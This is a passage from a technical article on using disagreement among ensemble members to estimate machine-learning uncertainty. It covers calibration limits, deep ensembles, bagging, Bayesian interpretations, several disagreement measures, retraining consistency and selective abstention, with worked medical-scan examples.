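The two rates are equal at every value of q, so they are also equal over the whole test set. Jiang and colleagues extend the proof to more than two classes and to a weaker form of calibration that averages over the classes. They also prove that the gap between error and disagreement is at most their measure of calibration error. In the CIFAR-10 tests, that limit was about three to four times the actual gap.

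The calibration assumption is demanding. If 95% of possible members answer "disease" on a group of scans, exactly 5% of those patients must be healthy, and almost every member is wrong about them. The earlier example with five members does not satisfy this assumption. When the error rate on hard inputs is 60%, two members disagree on 13.4% of all inputs but err on an average of 10.5%. When it is 98%, they disagree on 8.9% and err on 14.3%.

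Kirsch and Gal object that the method is circular in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022). The method is meant for data without labels, but checking that an ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labels. Anyone who has them can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their final version, but suggested that calibration may be safe to assume on data similar to the training data.

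Kirsch and Gal point out that the disagreement rate is the ensemble's predicted error, the error rate it would have if its vote shares were the true probabilities. The same calculation works for a single network's probabilities. Disagreement between separately trained models is therefore not an independent check on overconfidence, because if the ensemble is overconfident, its disagreement rate will be lower than its actual error rate.

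One experiment tested whether calibration can be assumed, using 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Three measures of calibration error rose with disagreement, both on CIFAR-10 test images and on a set that included images from another source. The theoretical limit is therefore weakest when disagreement is high, which is when a reliable estimate matters most. The actual error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the calibration measures do not explain why.

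The estimate can also be badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, networks fine-tuned on photographs misclassified 72% of sketches but disagreed on only 25%.

### Why a matching total does not certify one decision

Even when the disagreement rate exactly matches the error rate over a test set, individual decisions remain uncertain. Suppose 80% of possible members answer "disease" on each of 100 scans, and calibration holds, so 80 of the patients have it. Two random members disagree 32% of the time on each scan. A random member errs 20% of the time on the 80 scans that show disease and 80% of the time on the other 20, which gives 16 + 16 = 32 expected errors. The error rate for the whole group therefore matches the disagreement rate, although the error rate on each individual scan is either 20% or 80%. The match also applies to a random member and not to the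 ensemble, whose majority decision of "disease" is wrong on only 20 scans.

Nakkiran and Bansal found that disagreement matches the error rate only on average. It is higher than the error rate on many inputs and lower on many others. The two would match on each input if every input were either so easy that all classifiers got it right or so hard that each classifier picked an answer at random, but Nakkiran and Bansal found that real inputs do not divide this way.

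If two models disagree as often as each one is wrong, some of their errors occur where they agree. Suppose they choose between two answers on 100 inputs, each makes 10 errors, and they disagree on 10 inputs. Exactly one model is wrong on each of those 10, which accounts for 10 of the 20 errors. The other 10 errors fall on five inputs where both models are wrong. The models agree on 90 inputs and are wrong on 5.6% of these, and their chosen answers don't distinguish those five inputs from the other 85.

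## How members are made to differ, and what their spread then reflects

How often two models disagree depends on how their training differed. Varying the starting weights can reveal a different kind of uncertainty than varying the training examples.

### Starting weights and data order

Many different settings of a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, fit the training data about equally well, and the starting weights and the order of the examples influence which one a network reaches. The standard recipe for a deep ensemble relies on this. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set it out as follows:

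1. Choose a loss, such as log loss, whose expected value is lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities.
2. Give each of M networks of the same design its own random starting weights. The recommended M is 5.
3. Train each network separately on the whole training set, shuffling the examples differently for each.
4. Optionally, make a copy of each example in which every input value moves by 1% of its range in the direction that raises the loss, and train on the copy too.
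5. Average the networks' predicted probabilities.

When predicting a number, each network outputs an estimate and a variance around it. The ensemble's variance is the average of the members' variances plus the ambiguity. If three networks estimate a tumour's width as 8, 11 and 12 millimetres, each with a variance of 1, the ambiguity is 2.889 and the ensemble's variance is 1 + 2.889 = 3.889.

Spread from this recipe can show that the training data do not settle the answer. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, observe that the functions consistent with the data become more varied as inputs move away from it. But all the networks share one data set, one design and one training procedure, so the spread does not show mistakes that these cause in every run. According to *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026),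 which tests networks that stand in for engineering simulations, the method does not compare new inputs with the training data, so engineers have to test whether members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

### Members with a common origin

Some ensembles save resources by not training their members separately. In BatchEnsemble, members share most of their weights and each adds a small modification. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared four such members with a deep ensemble of four separately trained networks on handwritten digits, using a simple three-layer network. The BatchEnsemble members almost never disagreed, even on unfamiliar images, whereas the deep ensemble's members disagreed substantially.

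A similar problem can arise when engineers fine-tune every member from the same saved weights. Campi, Tondo and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging*, fine-tuned detectors this way to find living organoids (small lab-grown models of a patient's tumour) in microscope images. They could not vary the starting weights, so they varied the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate. Calibration error did not fall significantly as the ensembles grew to 20 members.

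Campi and colleagues suggest that the members were too similar because they all started from the same checkpoint. That is plausible, but they did not compare them with an ensemble that had different starting weights, and the test set had only 20 images. They also kept only the best-performing detectors from 80 combinations of settings, which may have reduced the variety. The same concern applies on a larger scale to chat models that share pretraining data.

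Changing the labels made more difference. Two experts had annotated the same images, one marking about 60 organoids per image and the other about 40. When all 20 members learned from a random mixture of both experts' labels, the calibration error was 0.15. When ten members learned from one expert's labels and ten from the other's, the error was 0.08, with similar detection accuracy. The spread then reflected the experts' different ideas of what counts as a living organoid. Campi and colleagues classify that difference as aleatoric uncertainty, so their ensemble is a counterexample to the common rule that disagreement among members measures only epistemic uncertainty.

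### Resampled training data

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, gives each member its own version of the training set. From N examples, the engineer draws N at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some examples appear several times and others not at all. The chance that a given example appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which approaches 1 − 1/e, or 0.632, for large N

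Spread from bagging can show that a decision depends on a few training examples. If the training set contains only one scan of a rare tumour, about 37% of the bootstrap samples omit it, and the members trained on those samples may classify the next such tumour differently from the rest.

Bagging suits decision trees because training them may involve no other randomness. Neural networks already vary because they start from different weights, and bagging leaves out over a third of the distinct training examples for each network. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their deep ensembles worse, and *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes it as often detrimental for deep networks. Bagging causes further problems when the training set is small.

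Resampling also cannot reveal ignorance about situations missing from the data. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) describes a program that learns by trial and error and has never received a reward. Every resample of its experience contains only zero rewards, so all the members may predict zero reward everywhere and agree even about situations the program has never encountered.

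### Different designs and input features

Random forests use bagging and also limit each split in a tree to a random subset of the features. Disagreement among the trees can then reveal that a decision rests on one measurement. If a diagnosis depends on a single blood test, trees that had little chance to use it will tend to disagree with trees that relied on it. Similarly, disagreement among networks of different designs can show that a decision depends on the design. Neither method exposes an error present throughout the training labels.

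Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested mixed designs by forming more than 1,000 ensembles of four from a pool of 304 image classifiers. Among ensembles whose members were equally good on average, mixed designs generally did slightly better than single designs. But the best ensembles usually consisted of the best individual networks, which gave nearly identical predictions. Choosing weaker networks to add variety made ensembles worse overall.

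Decision trees showed the opposite pattern, with the best random forest having the most disagreement. Abe and colleagues trace the difference to the members' capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern they can fit. In one experiment, they varied the size of simple classifiers of handwritten digits and found that disagreement rose with size until the classifiers could fit their training data perfectly, then fell. The ensemble improved throughout.

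### Rewarding disagreement during training

Engineers can also train members together and reward them for differing. One of the four methods that Abe and colleagues tested minimises

ensemble loss + (1 + γ) × (average member loss − ensemble loss)

The bracketed term is the gain from averaging, which measures disagreement. At γ = 0, the formula reduces to the average member loss, as in ordinary training. A negative γ puts less weight on each member's own performance and so encourages disagreement, while a positive γ discourages it. The researchers trained 574 ensembles on four image data sets and found that the effect depended on network size.

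| Training | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages disagreement | Better than ordinary training in 73% of 86 ensembles | Worse in 61% of 134, no significant change in another 29% |
| Discourages disagreement | Worse in 56% of 82 ensembles | Similar or better in 74% of 149 |

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an ordinary ensemble of three medium-sized networks was 71.49% accurate. Encouraging disagreement lowered accuracy to 71.10% at γ = −0.5 and 70.16% at γ = −0.9. Log loss and calibration error followed the same general pattern.

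Encouraging disagreement can hurt an ensemble of large classifiers because they are already right and confident on most inputs. Suppose four members all give the right answer a probability of 0.99. They can disagree only if at least one gives it a lower probability. If one drops to 0.59, the average falls to 0.89 and the log loss rises from 0.01 to 0.12. Small networks make more uncertain or wrong predictions, and differences between members can help with those. Differences can also help when networks predict numbers, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues confirmed that large networks predicting numbers could benefit from being encouraged to disagree.

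Forced disagreement may also be a worse sign of error. Abe and colleagues examined the inputs that produced the most disagreement in ensembles encouraged to disagree, and found that an ordinary ensemble would have classified most of them correctly. They did not directly measure how well disagreement ranks wrong decisions above right ones, but adding disagreement to right decisions makes wrong ones harder to pick out.

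Newer experiments also found that more variety does not reliably improve an ensemble. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) increased the variance of the starting weights in ensembles of diffusion models, which generate images. The members' outputs became slightly more varied, but the ensembles did not improve. Combining models helped most when the individual models were weak. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) adjusted how much members within a single network differed. Changing this setting traded accuracy against calibration, and no single value was best for both.

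### Training members for different assumed shifts

Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that spread from random starting weights mainly reflects chance in the training process. They would prefer the disagreement to come from members' different assumptions about how future inputs will differ from the training data.

In the CreDRO method, each member learns only from the examples in each batch on which its loss is highest, and its own δ sets the fraction of the batch it uses. With five members, the values of δ are 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. In a batch of 128 examples, the first member learns from the 64 hardest and the last learns from all 128.

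This selection follows from a worst-case calculation. Suppose future data contain the same kinds of example as the training data but in different proportions, with none more than 1/δ times as common as before. Average loss is then highest when the hardest fraction δ of examples makes up all the data. A member with δ = 0.5 is therefore trained for the case where future data consist entirely of the harder half of its training examples.

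CreDRO then takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each answer. All the probability distributions within these limits form a credal set. The uncertainty score is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads probability over the answers, and equals minus the sum of p × ln p over them. For Tuesday's scan, the members' probabilities of disease ran from 0.12 to 0.98. Within that range, entropy is highest at 0.5 (0.693) and lowest at 0.98 (0.098), so the score is 0.595. If all five members had given 0.6, the score would have been zero.

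Wang and colleagues tested how well the score separates familiar images (CIFAR-10) from unfamiliar ones. With 20 members and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set, a standard deep ensemble had an AUROC of 0.906. Adding either credal sets or the new training raised it to 0.916, and adding both raised it to 0.925. When the system rejected its most uncertain cases, the method also gave the best results on tissue images from hospitals whose scanners differed from those in training.

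The spread less clearly reflects uncertainty about the assumed shift. With five members, raising the lowest δ from 0.5 to 0.9 left the AUROC on CIFAR-100 at 0.914 and changed the results on four other sets by less than one percentage point. Wang and colleagues present this as robustness, but it also means that the size of the assumed shift hardly mattered. Mislabelled examples are another concern because they also have high loss. Randomly corrupting 20% of the labels reduced the AUROC on CIFAR-100 to 0.836, although selecting the hardest examples still worked better than selecting at random. The method also only changes the proportions of existing examples, so it cannot prepare any member for a disease that is missing from the training set.

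### Members as samples from a Bayesian posterior

The main theoretical argument for treating spread as a measure of ignorance comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian begins with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible setting of the weights. Multiplying each prior probability by the probability that those weights give to the training labels, then rescaling, produces the posterior. The prediction for a new input x is

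p(y | x, data) = average of p(y | x, w) over weights w drawn from the posterior

A deep ensemble averages predictions over the weights that its training runs happened to reach. If those weights resemble draws from the posterior, each member is one explanation consistent with the data, and disagreement among members reflects how much the predictions of such explanations differ.

Wilson and Izmailov defend a weaker version of this view, arguing that a good average needs network weights that fit the data well and make different predictions, but not true posterior samples. Separate training runs tend to reach different regions of low loss, while many standard Bayesian approximations explore only one region, where predictions are similar. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, developed a mathematical theory covering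 both approaches.

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, prove that a deep ensemble's average is exactly Bayesian if every member fits the training data as well as any weights can. But the prior is learned from the same data and puts all its probability on the members' weights. Since those weights all fit equally well, the posterior equals the prior. The same proof would apply to five identical copies of one best-fitting network, which never disagree. The proof therefore justifies averaging the members but does not show that the amount of spread among them is right.

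*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a very slow method of sampling from a posterior, to obtain reference predictions for a small network on CIFAR-10. This took more computation than 60 million ordinary training passes through the data. The paper compares other predictions with these, and the table shows how often they gave the same answer.

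| Prediction | Same answer on ordinary images | Same answer on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Another run of the reference method | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 79.3% |
| Single network | 85.5% | 72.0% |

The deep ensemble came much closer to the posterior than a single network did, but it was further from the posterior on corrupted images. It was more accurate than the reference on those images, at 77% against 71%, so being closer to the posterior is not always better. These figures are for averaged predictions, which can be good even when the spread among members is wrong.

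### When training removes the spread

Robin Young argues against the Bayesian reading of spread in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. The central example is equivalent to a problem with two coins. Coin A is fair. Coin B lands heads either 10% or 90% of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The task is to predict coin B's next toss, but all the data come from coin A and give no information about coin B.

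The best prediction for coin B is a 50% chance of heads, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If coin B's bias were known, the entropy would still be 0.325 nats. The difference, 0.368 nats, is the epistemic uncertainty, and tossing coin A more times does not reduce it.

Now suppose that several networks train on many simulated versions of this problem, half with each bias, and learn to predict coin B's toss from the record of coin A. Log loss has a unique minimum at 50%, so with enough training every network gives that answer and the disagreement disappears. Young's collapse theorem generalises this under three conditions:

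- The best possible prediction is within the networks' reach and is the only one that minimises the expected loss.
- Training converges to it from almost any random start.
- The measure of disagreement is bounded, changes continuously with the predictions and is zero when all members agree.

Expected disagreement then falls to zero however many members there are, while the epistemic uncertainty stays the same.

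In the experiment, eight small networks learned the coin problem. Young measured their Jensen-Shannon disagreement, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. Averaged over ten repeats, disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end. The true value was 0.368 throughout, which is the disagreement of an ensemble that samples the posterior, with half its members predicting 10% and half 90%. The early disagreement came from the networks' random starting weights, so it was not even a rough estimate of the true value.

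The ensemble's average is still 50% after the collapse, which is the right probability for someone who has seen only coin A, so the ensemble is not overconfident. But it no longer distinguishes a coin known to be fair from a coin with an unknown bias, so it no longer indicates that a few tosses of coin B would be worth collecting. The theorem concerns networks that train across many simulated problems, whereas a deep ensemble is trained once on a single data set.

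### When starting weights set the spread

Young's other theorem is closer to the ordinary case. It covers linear models with more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has inputs (1, 0) and the answer 3. Training moves w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ at its random starting value, because x₂ is zero.

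For a new input (1, 2), each member predicts 3 + 2w₂. If the starting weights have variance α², the members' predictions have variance 4α². With α = 0.1 the variance is 0.04, and with α = 1 it is 4, although the data and the fit to them are identical. In general,

variance of the members' predictions = α² × (squared length of the part of the input that no combination of training inputs can reproduce)

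If the true weights come from a prior with variance τ², the correct posterior variance has the same form with τ² in place of α². The ensemble's variance is therefore (α/τ)² times the correct variance, and this factor can be arbitrarily large or small. Young checked the formula with ensembles of 256 linear models, each with 60 weights and 20 training examples. The typical error was 1.9%, and the ensemble's variance matched the correct variance only when α equaled τ.

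In this linear setting, the theorem undermines the calibration of the variance but not its ranking of inputs. Changing α multiplies the variance on every input by the same factor, so the inputs keep the order they have under the correct posterior, from least to most uncertain. Young believes that practical ensembles, which stop training early and use tuned starting weights, fall between the cases the two theorems describe. Neither theorem establishes how far the spread of these ensembles departs from the truth.

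### Giving spread a Bayesian meaning with random priors

Engineers can choose the source of the spread deliberately instead of leaving it to the random starting weights. Osband and colleagues proposed a way to do this before Young's theorems appeared. Each member combines a trainable network with a second network, called its prior function, whose random weights never change. The engineer also gives each member a slightly different version of the data, by adding noise to the answers or by resampling. Training adjusts the first network until the sum of the two fits that data. The members agree where examples are plentiful, because the trainable network compensates for the prior function, but their different prior functions can make them disagree where there are few examples or none.

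For linear models, Osband and colleagues prove that this procedure draws exact samples from the posterior, under these conditions:

- The noise in the answers is Gaussian, with a known variance σ², and each member trains on answers with fresh noise of the same variance.
- The prior on the weights is Gaussian with variance λ, and each member's prior function uses weights drawn from it.
- Training fully minimises the squared error plus a penalty of σ²/λ times the squared size of the trainable weights.

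In the two-weight example, w₂ now varies between members as much as it does under the prior, so the spread on a new input is the right size if the prior is correct. Young accepts this result and describes the linear theorem as covering the remaining case, where starting weights do not come from the prior.

The proof does not extend to neural networks, although Osband and colleagues found that prior functions clearly improved ensembles that learn by trial and error. Somebody must still choose λ, and a badly chosen prior will give the ensemble a spread of the wrong size. Random priors would probably not prevent the collapse in the coin problem, because the simulated problems contain many tosses of coin B and members agree wherever data are plentiful.

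## Measures of agreement and disagreement

Researchers measure the spread of members' outputs in several ways, and two measures can rank the same pair of inputs in opposite orders. Some measures require only each member's chosen answer, while others require the probabilities that each member assigns to the possible answers.

### Six measures

In the table, M members choose among K possible answers. For a given answer, v is the share of members that vote for it, pᵢ is the probability that member i gives it, and p̄ is the average of those probabilities. H stands for entropy.

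| Measure | Formula | Range | What each member must output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | v for the winning answer | 1/K to 1 | An answer |
| Vote entropy | −(sum of v × ln v over the answers) | 0 to ln K | An answer |
| Pairwise disagreement | Pairs with different answers / all pairs | 0 to 1 | An answer |
| Standard deviation | √(average of (pᵢ − p̄)²) | 0 to 0.5 | A probability |
| Largest gap | Highest pᵢ − lowest pᵢ | 0 to 1 | A probability |
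| Jensen-Shannon disagreement | H(average prediction) − average of H(member's prediction) | 0 to ln K | A probability for every answer |

On Tuesday's scan, the members gave disease probabilities of 0.98, 0.90, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.12. Three vote for disease and two against, so the vote share is 0.6. The five members form ten pairs, and six of those pairs have different answers, so pairwise disagreement is also 0.6. With two possible answers and vote counts a and b, the formula is

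pairwise disagreement = 2ab / [M(M − 1)]

The disagreement rate in Theisen and colleagues' theorem allows the same member to be drawn twice, which would give 0.48 here. If the two members must be different, the measure equals, on average, the chance that two randomly drawn possible models disagree, regardless of ensemble size.

The standard deviation is the square root of the ambiguity. Some researchers divide by M − 1 instead of M, which gives 0.36 for Tuesday's scan instead of 0.33, so a threshold chosen for one version does not suit the other. *Tiny Deep Ensemble* (Ahmed, Hefenbrock and Tahoori, 2024) uses the largest gap and calls it "maximum disagreement". Its procedure compares every pair of members on every answer and keeps the largest difference. Subtracting the lowest probability from the highest for each answer and keeping the largest result gives the same number with less work.

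### Three scans compared

Suppose that five members produce these probabilities of disease on three other scans:

- **Undecided:** 0.5 from every member
- **Divided:** 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.5
- **Clear:** 0.99 from every member

A member at exactly 0.5 must still vote, and in the table it votes for disease.

| Measure | Undecided | Divided | Clear | Tuesday's scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
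| Vote share | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Vote entropy | 0 | 0.673 | 0 | 0.673 |
| Pairwise disagreement | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.438 | 0 | 0.326 |
| Largest gap | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.673 |
| Average entropy of members | 0.693 | 0.183 | 0.056 | 0.417 |
| Jensen-Shannon disagreement | 0 | 0.510 | 0 | 0.256 |

The undecided and divided scans have the same average, so telling them apart requires the members' separate outputs. Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Uncertainties from Ensemble Learners to Improve Decision-Making in Healthcare AI*, object to using disagreement alone, because members that all give 0.5 do not disagree even though the case is highly uncertain. Every disagreement measure in the table is zero for both the undecided scan and the clear one.

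Votes discard still more information. The divided scan and Tuesday's scan have the same 3–2 vote, but Jensen-Shannon disagreement is twice as high on the divided scan. Votes can also exaggerate small differences. Members that give probabilities of 0.51, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.49 split 3–2, while members that give 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.55 are unanimous. Pairwise disagreement is therefore higher for the first set (0.6 against 0), even though its standard deviation is lower (0.01 against 0.18). Only tests on labelled data can show which measure best picks out wrong decisions.

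### Doubt within members and doubt between them

Rearranging the definition of Jensen-Shannon disagreement splits the ensemble's total uncertainty into two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of members + Jensen-Shannon disagreement

The average entropy measures the uncertainty in the members' individual predictions, and Jensen-Shannon disagreement measures how much those predictions differ from one another. On the undecided scan, the average entropy accounts for all 0.693 nats of uncertainty. On the divided scan, it accounts for 0.183 nats, and disagreement accounts for the other 0.510.

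Jensen-Shannon disagreement also equals the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from each member's prediction to the average prediction. The KL divergence from p to q is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the answers. On the divided scan, each of the four confident members has a divergence of 0.637 from the average prediction, and the member at 0.5 has a divergence of 0. The Jensen-Shannon disagreement is therefore 4 × 0.637 / 5 = 0.510.

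Suppose that one member's probabilities are exactly right and that each member is equally likely to be that one. Under this strong assumption, Jensen-Shannon disagreement is the expected reduction in log loss from learning which member is right and using its prediction instead of the average. The reduction is zero on the undecided scan, where all the predictions are the same.

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes this split as arguably the most common entropy-based approach to uncertainty in machine learning. Its users normally call the two parts aleatoric and epistemic, which assumes that the uncertainty in each member's prediction reflects real randomness and that disagreement among members reflects missing knowledge.

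### Objections to the entropy split

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the arithmetic but dispute the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic". They argue that Jensen-Shannon disagreement measures conflict more than ignorance. Their example is a learner that knows nothing about the probability of an outcome and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its epistemic uncertainty should be maximal, but under the formula only 28% of its total uncertainty is epistemic. The share is 100% for the learner in Kirchhof and colleagues' example, which knows more because it has narrowed the probability to 0 or 1.

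The same pattern appears in a small ensemble. Five members that predict probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 have a Jensen-Shannon disagreement of 0.18, about a third of the figure for the divided scan, although they give a wider variety of probabilities.

The measure also depends on where the probabilities lie. Two members at 0.4 and 0.6 have a Jensen-Shannon disagreement of 0.020, while two at 0.8 and 1.0 have 0.075. Wimmer and colleagues count this as a defect because the members are equally far apart in both cases. It is less clearly a defect for someone who judges predictions by log loss, which penalises confident errors heavily.

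Their objection to the aleatoric label is harder to answer. The average entropy of the members is only an estimate of how random the outcome is, and it may be wrong. If five badly trained networks all gave a probability of 0.5 on a scan that any specialist could read, the split would label all of their uncertainty aleatoric. Wimmer and colleagues point out that this average is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

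They also question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. Before a learner has any data, its total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both have the same maximum, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty, even when the outcome is random.

Experiments supported some of these concerns. Wimmer and colleagues tested deep ensembles of ten networks and the Laplace approximation, which needs less computation and samples ten networks around a single trained one. They varied the training set from 1% to 100% of the available images. More training data should not change how random the outcomes are, but in three of four tests the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew. When they shrank the images to as little as 3 × 3 pixels, the deep ensembles' accuracy fell sharply while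 their Jensen-Shannon disagreement stayed very low.

The two methods also divided uncertainty differently. Both were trained on tall and wide rectangles, then tested on shapes closer to squares. The deep ensemble's added uncertainty was mostly within members, as the researchers expected, whereas the Laplace approximation's was mostly between members. This division therefore depends partly on how an engineer builds the ensemble.

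### Combining the margin with the spread

Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, propose a score that uses both the average and the spread. It takes the two answers with the highest average probabilities, p̄₁ and p̄₂, and the standard deviations of the members' probabilities for them, s₁ and s₂:

signal-to-noise ratio = (p̄₁ − p̄₂) / (s₁ + s₂)
gate = 1 − e^(−signal-to-noise ratio)
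uncertainty = 1 − gate × p̄₁

A tiny constant prevents division by zero when the members agree exactly. On Tuesday's scan, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, and both standard deviations are 0.364 (with division by M − 1). The ratio is therefore 0.27, the gate is 0.24 and the uncertainty is 0.86. If all five members had given 0.6, the gate would be almost 1 and the uncertainty would be 0.40.

The score avoids the problem that Tan and colleagues identified, since the undecided scan gets the maximum uncertainty of 1 and the clear scan gets 0.01. But the divided scan also gets 1, because the ratio is zero whenever the top two averages are equal, whatever the spread. The score therefore cannot show whether individual members are unsure or disagree with each other. A hospital can use it to decide whether to send a scan to a doctor, but not to find out why the ensemble is unsure.

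Gillis and colleagues present the score mainly as an alternative that takes less computation than measures that compare every pair of members. One such measure, the average KL divergence over all pairs, has no upper limit. On the divided scan it equals 2.25. If the confident members moved from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.9999 and 0.0001, it would more than double to 4.60, while Jensen-Shannon disagreement would rise only from 0.51 to 0.55.

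With 100 members and 1,000 possible answers, the pairwise measures took 176 and 738 microseconds per input, compared with 0.5 for the new score. Jensen-Shannon disagreement took 2.9 microseconds, so speed is a weak reason to replace it. For deep ensembles of five networks, the new score ranked CIFAR-10 images in almost the same order as Jensen-Shannon disagreement, with a rank correlation of 0.96, but the correlation was 0.77 on CIFAR-100.

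Gillis and colleagues attribute the lower figure to using only the top two answers, which they chose to do because disagreement about unlikely answers seldom affects the decision. They acknowledge that this is unsuitable when some errors are more serious than others. If members agreed on the two most likely diagnoses but disagreed about a rare and dangerous third, the score could remain low.

During training, the same variance gate can also reduce the weight of answers on which members disagree. This raised a CIFAR-10 deep ensemble's accuracy from 83.6% to 87.5% and lowered its expected calibration error from 0.049 to 0.023. Effects on calibration were smaller and less consistent elsewhere.

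### Retraining consistency

A hospital that retrains its classifier every month may also want to know whether a scan would get the same decision next month. Retraining consistency is the chance that two models trained by the same procedure give the same decision on an input. If an ensemble's members were trained by that procedure, one minus their pairwise disagreement on the input estimates this chance.

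*Wisdom of the Ensemble* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) studies consistency across successive versions of a model. Its example is a car-safety system that detects a distracted driver one day and, after retraining overnight, misses the same behaviour. This can happen even when overall accuracy stays the same. If two versions are each right on 92% of scans, the share that both get right can be anywhere from 84% to 92%. At 84%, the other 16% of scans change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

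Wang and colleagues prove that an ensemble's averaged prediction changes no more between versions than its members' predictions do on average. The change in the averaged prediction is the average of the members' changes, so changes in opposite directions cancel.

The theorem is about probabilities, however, and does not guarantee that decisions are equally stable. Suppose two members give disease probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and their retrained versions give 0.8 and 0.1. Each member's decision stays the same, but the average falls from 0.55 to 0.45, so the ensemble's decision changes from "disease" to "no disease".

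In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) used retraining consistency to find arbitrary decisions in fair classification, a field that often compares error rates between demographic groups. They trained 101 random forests on resampled versions of COMPAS, a data set on reoffending. Consistency was below 0.7 on about half of the test cases, meaning at most 82 of the 101 forests agreed. The forests were close to evenly split on nearly a quarter of the cases, so a person's classification depended on which forest was used.

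Cooper and colleagues found that individual models differed widely in their error rates for different groups. After accounting for this variation, they found little difference in error rates between groups on most of the benchmarks they tested. An audit of one model could therefore find unfairness that would not appear in a model from another training run.

One abstaining ensemble makes a decision only when consistency is at least 0.75, which requires at least 87 of its 101 models to agree. On an older census data set, single random forests had an error rate of 17%, while the abstaining ensemble had an error rate of 8% on the cases it accepted and close to 40% on those it rejected. Low consistency therefore identified many likely errors, but the same threshold would reject almost half of the COMPAS cases.

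Replacing each model with its own bagged ensemble reduced the number of rejected cases but raised the error rate on accepted census cases to 14%. Each bagged ensemble outputs its majority answer, even when the majority is narrow, so the ensembles can agree more often without being more accurate.

### Noise from having few members

Cooper and colleagues could use 101 models because each took little compute to train. Deep ensembles usually have five to ten members, too few to measure consistency well on a single input. If 80% of all possible models would answer "disease", five chosen at random would vote for disease 5–0 (0.8⁵, or 33% of the time), 4–1 (41%) or 3–2 (20%), and a majority would vote against it the remaining 6% of the time. Pairwise disagreement would be 0, 0.4 or 0.6 for the first three votes, whereas across all possible models it is 0.32.

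The last column of the table shows the lower limit of the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the share of possible models that would agree with a unanimous vote.

| Members | Chance of a unanimous vote if 80% of possible models agree | Lowest plausible share after a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 48% |
| 10 | 11% | 69% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 83% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 96% |

Five members can therefore all agree even when the models that the training procedure could produce are almost evenly split. These figures assume that the input was chosen in advance. Across a whole test set, unanimous votes are more reassuring if most inputs are easy, as the model of input difficulty showed.

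Small ensembles also tend to underestimate Jensen-Shannon disagreement. Suppose half of all possible members were certain of disease and half were certain of its absence. Disagreement among all of them would be 0.693, but ensembles of five would average 0.577. A threshold that works for five members may therefore be too low for 20.

### Abstaining when the vote is inconclusive

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, use a statistical test to deal with this noise. Their target is the answer that most possible models would give, and the selective ensemble decides as follows:

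1. Collect one vote from each member and count the votes for the two most popular answers.
2. Calculate how likely a split at least this uneven would be if both answers were equally popular among all possible models.
3. Give the leading answer if that probability is at most α, a limit chosen in advance, and abstain otherwise.

For any given input, the chance that the ensemble gives an answer other than the most common one among all possible models is then at most α, provided the members are drawn independently from the training procedure.

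At the usual limit of 0.05, an ensemble of five members can never give an answer, because even a 5–0 vote has a probability of 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.0625, counting unanimity in either direction. Six members pass the test if they are unanimous. Ten members need a vote of at least 9–1, and 20 need at least 15–5.

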